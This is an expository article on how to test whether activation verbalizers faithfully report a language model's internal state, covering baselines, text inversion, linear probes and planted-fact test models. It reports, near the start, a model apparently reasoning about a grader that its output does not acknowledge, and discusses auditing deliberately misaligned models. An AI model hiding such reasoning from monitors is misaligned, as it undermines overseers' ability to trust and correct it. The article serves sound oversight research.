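# How to test whether activation verbalizers report a language model's internal state

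## What activation verbalizers are and what a test of one could measure

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes numbers from inside another language model and writes sentences about them. It is meant to let people read what the other model represents while it works, including things that model leaves out of its answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how researchers used a verbalizer during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model's output did not acknowledge this reasoning.

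A finding like that is useful only if the sentences describe the model under study. A verbalizer is a fluent language model, so it can also produce a convincing sentence by recovering the text that model was reading, by drawing on its own general knowledge, or by guessing. To test for this, researchers first have to decide what the sentence is supposed to describe.

### How numbers become sentences

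A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the current vector and information from earlier positions, then adds it to the vector. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

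An activation is the vector that a language model computes at one layer and one token position. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, each activation has 3,840 numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes activations as the numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out.

To use a verbalizer, an experimenter runs the model under study, the target model, on some text and saves one or more activations. The experimenter then writes a prompt for a second model with a placeholder token in it, inserts the saved activation at the placeholder, and has the second model generate text. The second model usually starts as a copy of the target, because a copy arranges information in its activations in much the same way. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo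 and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the two models differ, even methods that otherwise need no training require a learned mapping from the target's activations to the second model's.

Verbalizers come in three families:

- **Training-free patching** inserts the activation into an unmodified model and relies on that model's existing ability to put it into words. Patchscopes and SelfIE work this way.
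- **Trained question answering** fine-tunes the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and known answers. LatentQA is the name of the task, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose versions that they call activation oracles.
- **Autoencoding** trains the verbalizer together with a reconstructor, a model that must rebuild the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Slava Chalnev independently reached a closely related design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

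The families differ in ways that affect testing. An oracle receives a question, whose wording can give away the answer. An NLA receives no question, but the text it writes needs interpretation. In most experiments another language model interprets it, and that model's own knowledge and tendencies can influence the result.

### Six quantities

Suppose a model correctly answers B to a four-option question. An experimenter then writes above the question that a Stanford professor favours D, and the model changes its answer to D. It writes only the letter. The experimenter takes an activation from just before the letter and gives it to a verbalizer.

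*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes experiments of this type on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They used four hints, including a professor's opinion and a block of metadata containing an answer. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, hints toward a wrong option made Qwen choose that option 15 to 35 percentage points more often.

Here are six sentences a verbalizer might write about the example. Each would be true for a different reason.

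| Quantity | Possible sentence | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Input content | "A professor recommends option D." | The prompt contains that remark. |
| Encoded content | "This activation marks D as the recommended option." | Someone can recover the recommended letter from this one vector, without the prompt. |
| Target-only knowledge | "The model has learned that B is correct." | The target's weights hold that fact. The test also needs a verbalizer whose own weights do not. |
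| Information in use | "The model is taking its answer from the professor's letter." | Changing the internal representation of that letter from D to C changes the answer to C. |
| Counterfactual behaviour | "Without the remark, the model would answer B." | A rerun without the remark gives B. |
| Usefulness to an auditor | "The model defers to authority." | The sentence succeeds if people who read it diagnose the error more often than people who do not. |

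Researchers can easily build a test for one row and report it as a test for another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used transcripts of about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marked the correct option or always marked an incorrect one. They checked whether the NLA's text correctly stated which it was. Bazzani and Mossing also used black squares, but theirs marked the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. They checked whether the model's wrong answer changed when they removed the misleading mark, and asked a judge to work this out from the NLA's text. The two tests look almost the same, but Bazzani and Mossing note that the earlier one is about a fact in the transcript, while theirs is about what the model would have done.

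A single activation does not necessarily encode every detail of the preceding text, so a verbalizer's statement can be true of the prompt even if the activation does not contain that information.

Most people who hope a verbalizer will reveal something new are thinking of target-only knowledge. Li and colleagues use the term privileged information for what can be learned from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. In their example, a verbalizer is asked for the home country of a person called Alice, which the prompt does not give. The verbalizer might find the country in the target's activations, or it might answer from what it already associates with Alice. To rule out the second possibility, researchers can use a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known secret, objective or flaw. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that hint at a secret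 word but never state it, so the word exists only in the target's weights.

To show that the target model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene inside it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take their standard from an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

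Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar with an NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the NLA's text suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited that text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the target's activation as it ran, a technique called steering. Strong enough steering changed the ending to "mouse" or "house", but it worked only about half the time.

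Šekrst and Geld argue, about a similar experiment on rewards, that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to an extra instruction in the prompt. The steering then shows that some state affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning toward one output. In the running example, swapping D for C inside the model would show that a representation of the letter affects the answer, but not that the model trusts professors.

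Counterfactual behaviour is easier to check because doing so doesn't require examining the model's internals. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They collected many such prompt edits and asked an agent to predict, from the original transcript, whether each edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle or an NLA did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, a judge found that the NLA's text explicitly stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

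Usefulness differs from accuracy, because an inaccurate sentence can still help an auditor. If the verbalizer wrote that a Harvard professor had recommended D, the detail would be wrong, but the auditor would still look in the right place. An accurate sentence about the professor would add nothing for an auditor who had already read the prompt. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with an NLA were better than baseline agents at discovering the root cause. They also documented false claims about the input in NLA text.

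### Four sources of a correct answer

Suppose we ask an activation oracle whether the professor's remark in the running example influenced the answer, and it correctly replies "yes". This counts as a success when we score accuracy, but accuracy is only a proxy for whether the oracle reports the model's internal state, because the same "yes" can have four sources.

It may come from the target's state, which is what the test is for.

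The oracle's answer may come from text inversion, which means recovering nearby input text from the activation and reasoning from it. In that case, the oracle recovers the professor's remark and the letter D, and draws the obvious conclusion. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, about 600,000 of the oracles' roughly one million training examples involve identifying words before or after a given position. The same post describes a model that has just written "modular arithmetic" and is about to revise its reasoning. If the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the uncertainty or only the words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also names text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

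The answer may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. A verbalizer that knows B is correct can infer that a model answering D was probably misled. In Denamganaï's experiment, the hints that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the comparison hints pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway, which was usually right. Denamganaï found that a rule attributing the answer to the hint whenever the hinted option was wrong reached an AUC of 0.82 on the MMLU items, without using any information about the model. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored subsets in which every hint pointed to a wrong option.

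Finally, the answer may be a guess that the question prompted. People usually ask whether a remark influenced an answer because they suspect it did, so a guess of "yes" is probably right. Open questions prompt stock guesses too. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an oracle that was asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems. Its guesses included "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. Some of those guesses would have been right if the problems had been easier.

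So the basic comparison is between the score with the real activation and the best score that anyone can get without it. Write q for the question, h for the real activation, x for the visible text, h′ for an activation from a different input, and S for the score:

Δ = S(q, h) − max{ S(q), S(q, x), S(q, h′) }

S(q) is the verbalizer's score when it receives the question but no activation, which measures how well it does from guessing and prior knowledge. S(q, x) is the text-only baseline, the score of a model that reads the visible text but never sees an activation. S(q, h′) is the verbalizer's score with a swapped activation, a control that detects answers any activation would produce. A verbalizer that scored 0.80 on all of Denamganaï's MMLU items would score 0.02 below the shortcut, which scores 0.82.

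Some studies also rescale the difference, because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. Denamganaï divides the gain of a score S over a swapped-evidence floor F by the distance from that floor to a perfect score, which gives (S − F) / (1 − F). In one experiment, a judge used NLA text to pick out true descriptions of a conversation. It scored 0.615 with text from the right conversation and 0.563 with text from the wrong one, which is a rescaled gain of about 12%.

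Both positive and negative values of Δ need careful interpretation. A positive value may only mean that the baseline was weak. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the document. This is decent evidence that Qwen's activations held something Qwen could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a good enough reader could get the information from the text.

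A negative value can also mislead, because the text-only reader sees the whole prompt while the verbalizer may get only a single vector. An auditor would normally have both the prompt and the activation, so the better comparison for an auditor is S(q, x, h) − S(q, x), the gain from adding the activation to the text. Karvonen and colleagues' test of prompt edits had this form.

For some questions there is no gain to find. Let Y be a fact that the text T settles, and let Z be the verbalizer's output. Denamganaï proves that

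I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The verbalizer's output cannot contain more about such a fact than the activation does, and the activation cannot contain more than the text. The argument goes further. A model's activations follow entirely from its input and its weights, so a reader who knew the weights and had unlimited computing power could work out every activation from the text. What activations offer to everyone else is information about the weights, such as a secret from fine-tuning or a disposition to follow professors. Real readers have limited computing power, and may still find a fact easier to get from an activation than from the text.

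### What a linear probe shows

Suppose the verbalizer's text never mentions the professor. Either the activation at that position does not contain the information, or it does and the verbalizer failed to put it into words. Researchers usually test for the information with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe works on examples it was not trained on, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract.

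In Denamganaï's hint experiment, a probe on Qwen's activations distinguished answers caused by the hint from those that were not, with an AUC of 0.73 on MMLU. The AUC for Gemma was 0.87. Knowledge of the right answers does not seem to explain this, because the probe reached 0.84 on the Qwen questions where the model's unhinted answer was also wrong, though with a wide interval of 0.67 to 0.96. Yet none of the 465 NLA explanations of Qwen's activations at that position, or the 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) likewise distinguishes between concepts that a probe can decode from the activation and concepts that appear in the oracle's answer.

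Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to NLAs did not raise scores on the hint test. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that activations may contain little information about counterfactual behaviour. Denamganaï's probe results are evidence against this as a general explanation, although the models and hints were different.

A probe can succeed on information that the target does not use. It can also miss information that is present at another layer or position, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out. The probe may also have learned the answer itself instead of finding it in the target's activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports an AUC of 0.77 for a probe trained to detect answers that a user's preference had swayed, but warns that this was measured on the probe's own training data and may reflect memorization.

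In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. They trained the same probe on labels assigned at random to words and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on the real labels. High accuracy on both shows mainly that the probe can memorize. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) use a related check that suits verbalizers well. They train a probe on the input vectors before any layer has processed them. If that probe predicts the labels as well as the method under test, the labels could be read from the input.

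### Plausible explanations and valid tests

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to someone who knows the context, and faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. "The model followed the professor" is a plausible explanation for every prompt that contains a professor's hint, but it is faithful only when the hint changed the output.

Some researchers claim only the weaker property. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a statement plausible if, for example, it says that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. The paper avoids the word "true" because it could imply accuracy about the underlying computation, for which the paper has no ground truth.

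The other distinction comes from psychological testing, where construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named for. For example, a vocabulary test with long, convoluted instructions may partly measure patience.

Singh and colleagues apply the idea to experiments on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal states. In the original experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic either left a model's activations alone or added a vector for some concept, then asked the model whether anything had been injected. A model could do well by detecting only that something was unusual, rather than that its activations had been changed, because the only unusual trials were the ones with an injection. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which they used the prompt to push the model toward a concept without adding a vector. Four open-weight models frequently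 classified those trials as injections too.

The same remedy works for tests of verbalizers, which can include cases where the intended explanation of a good score and its rival predict different answers. For every prompt in which the hint changed the model's answer, Denamganaï included another in which the same hint pointed to the answer the model already preferred. In both transcripts, a hint names a letter and the model then chooses it. A verbalizer that always attributes the answer to the hint is therefore correct only for the prompts where the hint changed the answer.

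## Attribute questions that can be answered without the activation

Many tests of verbalizers have included no such cases. One widely used benchmark asks for simple facts about something named in a text, such as the currency of the United States. A verbalizer can answer correctly by finding "dollar" in the target's activation, or by finding only "United States" and supplying the currency from its own memory. Li and colleagues measured the text-only baseline for this benchmark.

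### How the activation enters the second model

To extract a fact with Patchscopes, an experimenter saves the vector at the last token of a name, such as "States" in a passage that mentions the United States. A second copy of the model is given the unfinished sentence "The largest city in x", where "x" is the placeholder. The experimenter replaces the vector for "x" with the saved one at a chosen layer, and the second copy continues the sentence.

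Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Patchscopes* that, with their method, the layers after the insertion can add information. A continuation of "New York City" therefore shows that the model can get from the saved vector to the city without seeing the rest of the passage, but not that the vector contained the city.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, insert the vector in much the same way, but they ask for a summary instead of a particular fact. A language model tends to keep writing once it has started, so they score each word of the summary by how much it depends on the activation:

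relevancy of word i = P(word i | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word i | prompt, earlier words)

If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may account only for "Mount Everest", and the rest may follow from the name. Checking for this helps detect content that comes from the verbalizer's own associations, but it doesn't help detect text inversion, because a name recovered from the passage would also get a high score.

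In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) train the second model with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). They put an instruction in front of an ordinary question. For example, they tell the target to be a pirate and then ask what color the sky is. They save the target's activations at layer 15, feed them into layer 0 of a copy of the target, and train the copy to answer questions such as "How will the assistant speak?" The training set has 16,732 examples.

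Pan and colleagues saw that text inversion could undermine this training. If the copy received the activations for the instruction itself, it could learn to read the word "pirate" from them. So for some examples they supplied only the activations for the question about the sky, which still contain information about the instruction because the activations at each position depend on earlier positions.

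In Li and colleagues' experiments, LIT receives a vector for every token of the text, while Patchscopes receives only one vector.

### The benchmark and its first scores

The benchmark is called feature extraction. Each item consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, currency, dollar). The target reads a text fragment containing the subject, the question is about the relation, and the object is the right answer. In one item, the fragment is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the question is what the official currency is.

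Ghandeharioun and colleagues used these items to compare Patchscopes with linear probes on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They kept only items that GPT-J already completed correctly from a plain text prompt, so a text-only baseline using that prompt would have scored 100%. This suited their aim of testing whether a single vector, taken out of its context, still leads to a fact the model is known to have. Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on 6 of 12 relations. On currencies, Patchscopes scored 51% and the probe scored 18%.

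Pan and colleagues moved the benchmark to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Across six relations, LIT beat Patchscopes by an average of 38 percentage points and linear probes by 32. However, they took the probe scores from the Patchscopes paper, where the target was GPT-J, so the 32-point gap is between methods applied to different models. The comparison had no text-only baseline.

### The same questions from text alone

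Li and colleagues added a text-only baseline, in which they gave the fragment and the question as ordinary text to the same model that served as target and verbalizer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average accuracy was 0.64 for LIT, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the text-only baseline. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68, in the same order.

This shows that the text is enough to reach LIT's average score, but not that a verbalizer could recover the text from the activations. To test that, Li and colleagues trained a separate model, an inverter, to write out the original text from layer-15 activations. They trained it on 8.8 million passages from other sources, then gave its output to an ordinary Llama model along with the question.

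The inverter recovered the fragments almost word for word when it had the vectors for all tokens, scoring 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100. With a single vector, the best inverter scored 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure and the year but changes the stadium.

The table below shows the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column uses T5-Base, a small model that was the better inverter for single vectors.

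| Relation (number of questions) | Original text | LIT | Text recovered from all vectors | Patchscopes | Text recovered from one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency (128) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food's country (36) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
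| Product's company (864) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation (176) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The text recovered from all vectors scores within 0.01 of the original text on every relation, so text inversion could explain most of LIT's success. The exceptions are the two athlete relations, where LIT beat the text-only baseline by 7 and 8 points, both statistically significant differences.

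Those two relations contain two thirds of the questions, but the published averages weight every relation equally. If every question counts equally instead, LIT leads the baseline on Llama by about 0.71 to 0.66 but still trails it on Ministral by about 0.66 to 0.69. "No better than text" is a fair summary of the whole benchmark, but it isn't true of every part.

Text recovered from one vector gives higher scores than Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, and lower scores on athletes and stars.

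### How the scoring rules shape the result

An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens. This penalizes a model that restates the question before answering. LIT learned to answer briefly during training, while the text-only model had no such training, so the rule may explain LIT's lead on athletes.

Practice with the question format evidently does not produce the lead by itself. Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model on the LatentQA questions, using text in place of activations. Given the text recovered from all vectors, this model scored 0.52 on positions and 0.39 on sports, worse than the untrained model. The cause of the lead remains unknown.

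Patchscopes benefits from a different rule. The experimenters insert the saved vector at each of Llama's 32 layers in turn, which produces 32 outputs, and they count the question as correct if any of them contains the answer. If each output had an independent chance p of being right by luck, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.28. The outputs resemble one another, so the true benefit is smaller, but it's still a large advantage over a method that gets one attempt.

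Li and colleagues checked this on a separate dataset of invented people, shuffling their favorite sports and games so that names gave no clue. They asked a text-only Llama model each question 32 times and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. The model scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, while Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27. Since the text gave no information about the answers, most of the Patchscopes score could come from repeated guessing among a few popular sports and games.

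When Li and colleagues inserted the layer-15 vector at only one layer, the average Patchscopes score on feature extraction fell from 0.38 to about 0.10. Part of this drop may come from the choice of layer rather than the smaller number of attempts. Text recovered by inverting one vector beats this single-output version on five of the six relations. Li and colleagues write that inversion always wins when the layers are matched, but in their results it does not beat Patchscopes on constellations or LIT on either athlete relation.

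The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When the researchers reran the experiment one job at a time instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and the score on sports reached 0.86, above the text-only baseline.

### Where the answer comes from

If a text-only baseline scores as well as the verbalizer on a benchmark, the benchmark cannot establish that the verbalizer has access to the target's internals, because the baseline has no such access. The verbalizer may still have used the activation.

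The baseline reads the fragment about New Zealand, but LIT gets only the activations and a question about "the official currency of x". Unless it guesses, it has to get the country from the activations. Guessing from the question alone doesn't work well here. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, it scored 0.00 on currencies and no more than 0.20 on any relation. Ministral knows the currencies, since it scored 0.85 on them from text. It probably had not learned to read another model's activations, and the researchers say that better training might help.

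To answer correctly, therefore, the verbalizer has to identify New Zealand, and then something has to connect New Zealand with the dollar. When asked for the official currency, LIT mistakenly named the "New Zealand fifty-cent coin", which repeats the fragment and shows the first step without the second. It answered correctly when the question asked for the monetary unit instead.

The benchmark cannot show which model performs the second step. The target may have already connected New Zealand with the dollar by layer 15. Or the verbalizer may have made that connection, since the target had not been asked about currencies when it read the fragment. The answer is the same in both cases because both models started with the same knowledge.

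This also limits Pan and colleagues' argument that LIT is reliable because it could not do so well on reading tasks if it were hallucinating. That is a good argument that LIT gets the subject from the activations, but a verbalizer could identify the subject correctly and still give a made-up account of the target's knowledge about it.

The wording of the question can even override the first step. When Li and colleagues added a false statement to the New Zealand question, that the currency must be the shekel, LIT output that the currency "is indeed the Shekel".

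### Does text inversion count as failure?

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion the usual objection to methods that read activations in natural language. Li and colleagues explain that the objection matters because a verbalizer that describes only the input, which the experimenter already has, is of questionable value for interpretability.

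But an activation does encode text, and a verbalizer that recovers the text is correctly reporting something about the activation, which can be informative. The stadium example suggests that a single vector may preserve the year of a move in a form that an inverter can recover, but not the name of the place. Text inversion could show what survives at a given layer and position, although an inverter may fail to recover information that is there.

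*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests a verbalizer on questions about a text it cannot see. The paper treats the scores as a measure of what can be recovered from one layer of the target model, and states that they are not a causal explanation of the model's behavior.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses text inversion as the method. Its inverter receives the last activation from a text of up to 64 tokens and writes a reconstruction without seeing any question. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so people can inspect the recovered text before relying on an answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the best version scored 0.62, compared with 0.48 for LIT and 0.42 for an activation oracle.

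The comparison isn't entirely even, because LIT and the oracle answer the questions themselves, while a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, answers for the inverter. Before a further stage of training, the inverter scored only 0.39 with the same model answering, so the larger model does not explain the whole lead. But Qwen3-32B also supplied the rewards in that stage and judged the final answers, so the inverter may partly have learned to write text that suits Qwen3-32B.

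Zhao and colleagues also tested the methods on summaries of patient notes, where they reported a floor from answering with no context and a ceiling from answering with the original text. Their final inverter identified the patient's sex 70% of the time, the same as the floor, so this score gives no evidence that it recovered the patient's sex from the activation. LIT scored 100%. On names, where the floor was zero and the ceiling 100%, LIT was right 9% of the time and made up a name 90% of the time. The final inverter was right 3% of the time and made up a name 10% of the time.

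Questions that can be answered from text can therefore be used to rank verbalizers. The answer to the black-square test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is in the transcript, but an NLA that gives it correctly more often than another is conveying more of what the activation encodes. For a fair ranking, the verbalizers need the same activations, the same number of attempts and the same model interpreting their output. A poor score is also informative, because if a verbalizer often misses plain facts about the input, its failure to mention a hidden objective is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

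Text inversion can also help people who cannot see all of the text. Pan and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a famous person, then hid that instruction. They gave LIT only the activations for the user's messages, and gave GPT-4 the whole visible conversation, including the model's replies. LIT did better than GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on 25 varied people and by 18.7 points on 25 scientists. In one conversation, the model hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. LIT gave more precise information that pointed to Shannon.

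That result is evidence that the activations contained information GPT-4 could not get from the visible conversation. The name was in the hidden instruction, so the result is not evidence of knowledge held only in the target's weights. LIT would be useful here to an outside auditor without access to that instruction, but the developer who wrote it would learn nothing new.

Li and colleagues suggest testing for knowledge that only the target has by collecting questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when they read the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activation, that answer is unlikely to have come from the verbalizer's own memory. Researchers can also create such differences deliberately by building a model organism.

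## Facts planted in the target model that the verbalizer has not learned

Suppose researchers invent a person called Gravos Brixuna and train a target model on texts that name Veloria as Brixuna's home country, but do not teach the verbalizer either name. They then run the target on the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" and ask the verbalizer which country this person comes from. Neither the sentence nor the verbalizer's training mentions Veloria, so a correct answer has to come from the target.

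Li and colleagues built such a test, called PersonaQA. It has 72 invented people, each with a home country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers had other language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned the target on these texts.

### Three versions of the facts

PersonaQA comes in three versions, which differ in how much a verbalizer could guess from the name. In the correlated version, the facts match what the name suggests, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version assigns the same facts to names at random, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses made-up words for everything, so Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

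The table shows LIT's accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The column for original facts uses activations from the shuffled target, but an answer is correct there if it matches the person's fact from before the shuffle.

| Attribute | Correlated, text only | Correlated, LIT | Shuffled, LIT | Shuffled target scored on original facts, LIT | Fantasy, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
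| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

In the correlated version, LIT scores higher than the text-only baseline on every attribute, but its scores fall to nearly zero when the facts no longer suit the names. The correlated version alone therefore isn't enough to show that LIT read the planted facts. Patchscopes also scores zero on the fantasy version, and repeated guessing could explain most of its score on the shuffled one.

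For 94% of people, LIT instead gave the original fact, naming the country that suited the person's name. It did this even though the target had learned otherwise from hundreds of texts, for example that Aziz was French. Li and colleagues conclude that LIT was answering from its own knowledge.

LIT could also be correctly reporting an association that the activations contain. The target learned during its original training that some names are common in Pakistan, and fine-tuning may not have erased this. Neither explanation accounts for why LIT named the original country more often for the shuffled target (0.94) than for the target that had learned those countries (0.72). In any case, LIT was not reporting the planted facts.

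The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts. When Li and colleagues gave it openings such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it recalled between 50% and 92% of them, depending on the attribute, while a model without the fine-tuning recalled none. But LIT would have had to produce "Zephyrball", a word it had never seen, from a set of vectors. The target also does not need to retrieve a favorite sport to process the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna", so the fact may have been in its weights but not in the activations that LIT received.

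### When only the verbalizer knows the facts

Li and colleagues next removed the vocabulary problem by teaching the verbalizer about the fantasy world too. They enlarged the world to 200 people and gave each attribute at most ten possible values. The target learned about all 200 people and the verbalizer about 160. On the other 40, LIT scored between 0.15 and 0.33, and Patchscopes between 0.18 and 0.47.

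These scores could mean that the verbalizer, now that it knew the words, was reading the target's knowledge. To check, the researchers gave the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never learned about these people. They expected a faithful verbalizer to score zero, since this model had no knowledge of them to report. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50.

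Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 0.24 with the facts planted in the target model and 0.27 without them. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37. The two tests seem to have used different people, so the small differences mean little, but the scores give no evidence that planting the facts helped.

But a verbalizer can score above zero by guessing. If it picks at random from the ten possible sports, it will be right 10% of the time when all ten are equally common. If they aren't, always picking the most common one will do better. Patchscopes also gets 32 attempts at each question, and 32 random picks from ten values would include the right one about 97% of the time. So it could reach 0.50 without any information about the individual people.

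LIT's scores also look more like guesses from a familiar list than memories of particular people. Before it learned to read activations, the verbalizer could recall 97% of the sports and 93% of the foods of the people it had studied. If LIT had recognized the names in the reverse test and recalled the facts, it should have scored far above 0.26 on sports and 0.45 on foods. The verbalizer still failed, because it gave specific answers when the target had none. But nobody had trained it to say "I don't know", and its failure to do so is only weak evidence that it substitutes its own memories for the target's.

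### Whether the fact was there to read

A verbalizer's failure to report a fact counts against it only if the fact was in the activation. Li and colleagues checked this in the 200-person world with linear probes. Each probe received the layer-15 vector at the last token of "My name is [name]". They trained it on 160 people and had it predict an attribute for the other 40. This can work only if the target model represents an attribute such as "plays Zephyrball" in a similar way for different people.

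The probes scored between 0.18 (for countries) and 0.38 (for foods). With 40 people, 0.18 means seven correct predictions, and random guessing among ten equally common values would get at least seven right about one time in ten. A score of 0.38 means 15 correct predictions, which is hard to attribute to luck unless one food was much more common than the rest. So the activations probably held some information about foods, but the result for countries shows very little.

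The low scores don't show that the information was missing either. Each probe had to learn weights for 4,096 numbers from about 16 examples per value, and the researchers ran the fitting procedure for only five iterations. The target itself could recall only 20% of the countries, so there was also little for a probe to find there, and LIT scored 0.20 on them as well.

LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on the original fantasy version, so neither could extract these facts from this sentence. Without a probe for this version, we can't tell whether the verbalizer failed or the activations lacked the facts.

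### Activation oracles on planted facts

Karvonen and colleagues recreated the shuffled version with 100 people and tested activation oracles on it. They chose this version because its answers are ordinary words that an oracle has already learned. Each oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, which did not contain the planted facts.

On the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. Often only three to five people shared a given value, so a blind guess would usually be right a few percent of the time. This is modest evidence that the oracles obtained information from the target's weights that was not in the prompt and that they had not learned themselves. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles for that model did about equally well whichever training data they had, so the larger training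 mixture doesn't explain the higher score.

It's hard to say how good 14% is, because the targets' own accuracy depended on how the question was phrased. They correctly answered over 80% of questions like "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55% of questions like "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where chance is 50%. On those yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets, probably because the activations contained information that the targets failed to use. An oracle can also beat its target by using its own knowledge, but the shuffle makes that knowledge useless here.

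### Secret words

Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained the model organisms that hint at a secret word without stating it, as in the party game Taboo. A taboo model suits this kind of test better than a model trained on a fantasy biography, because the verbalizer has already learned words like "moon" but not which word this target was trained to hint at.

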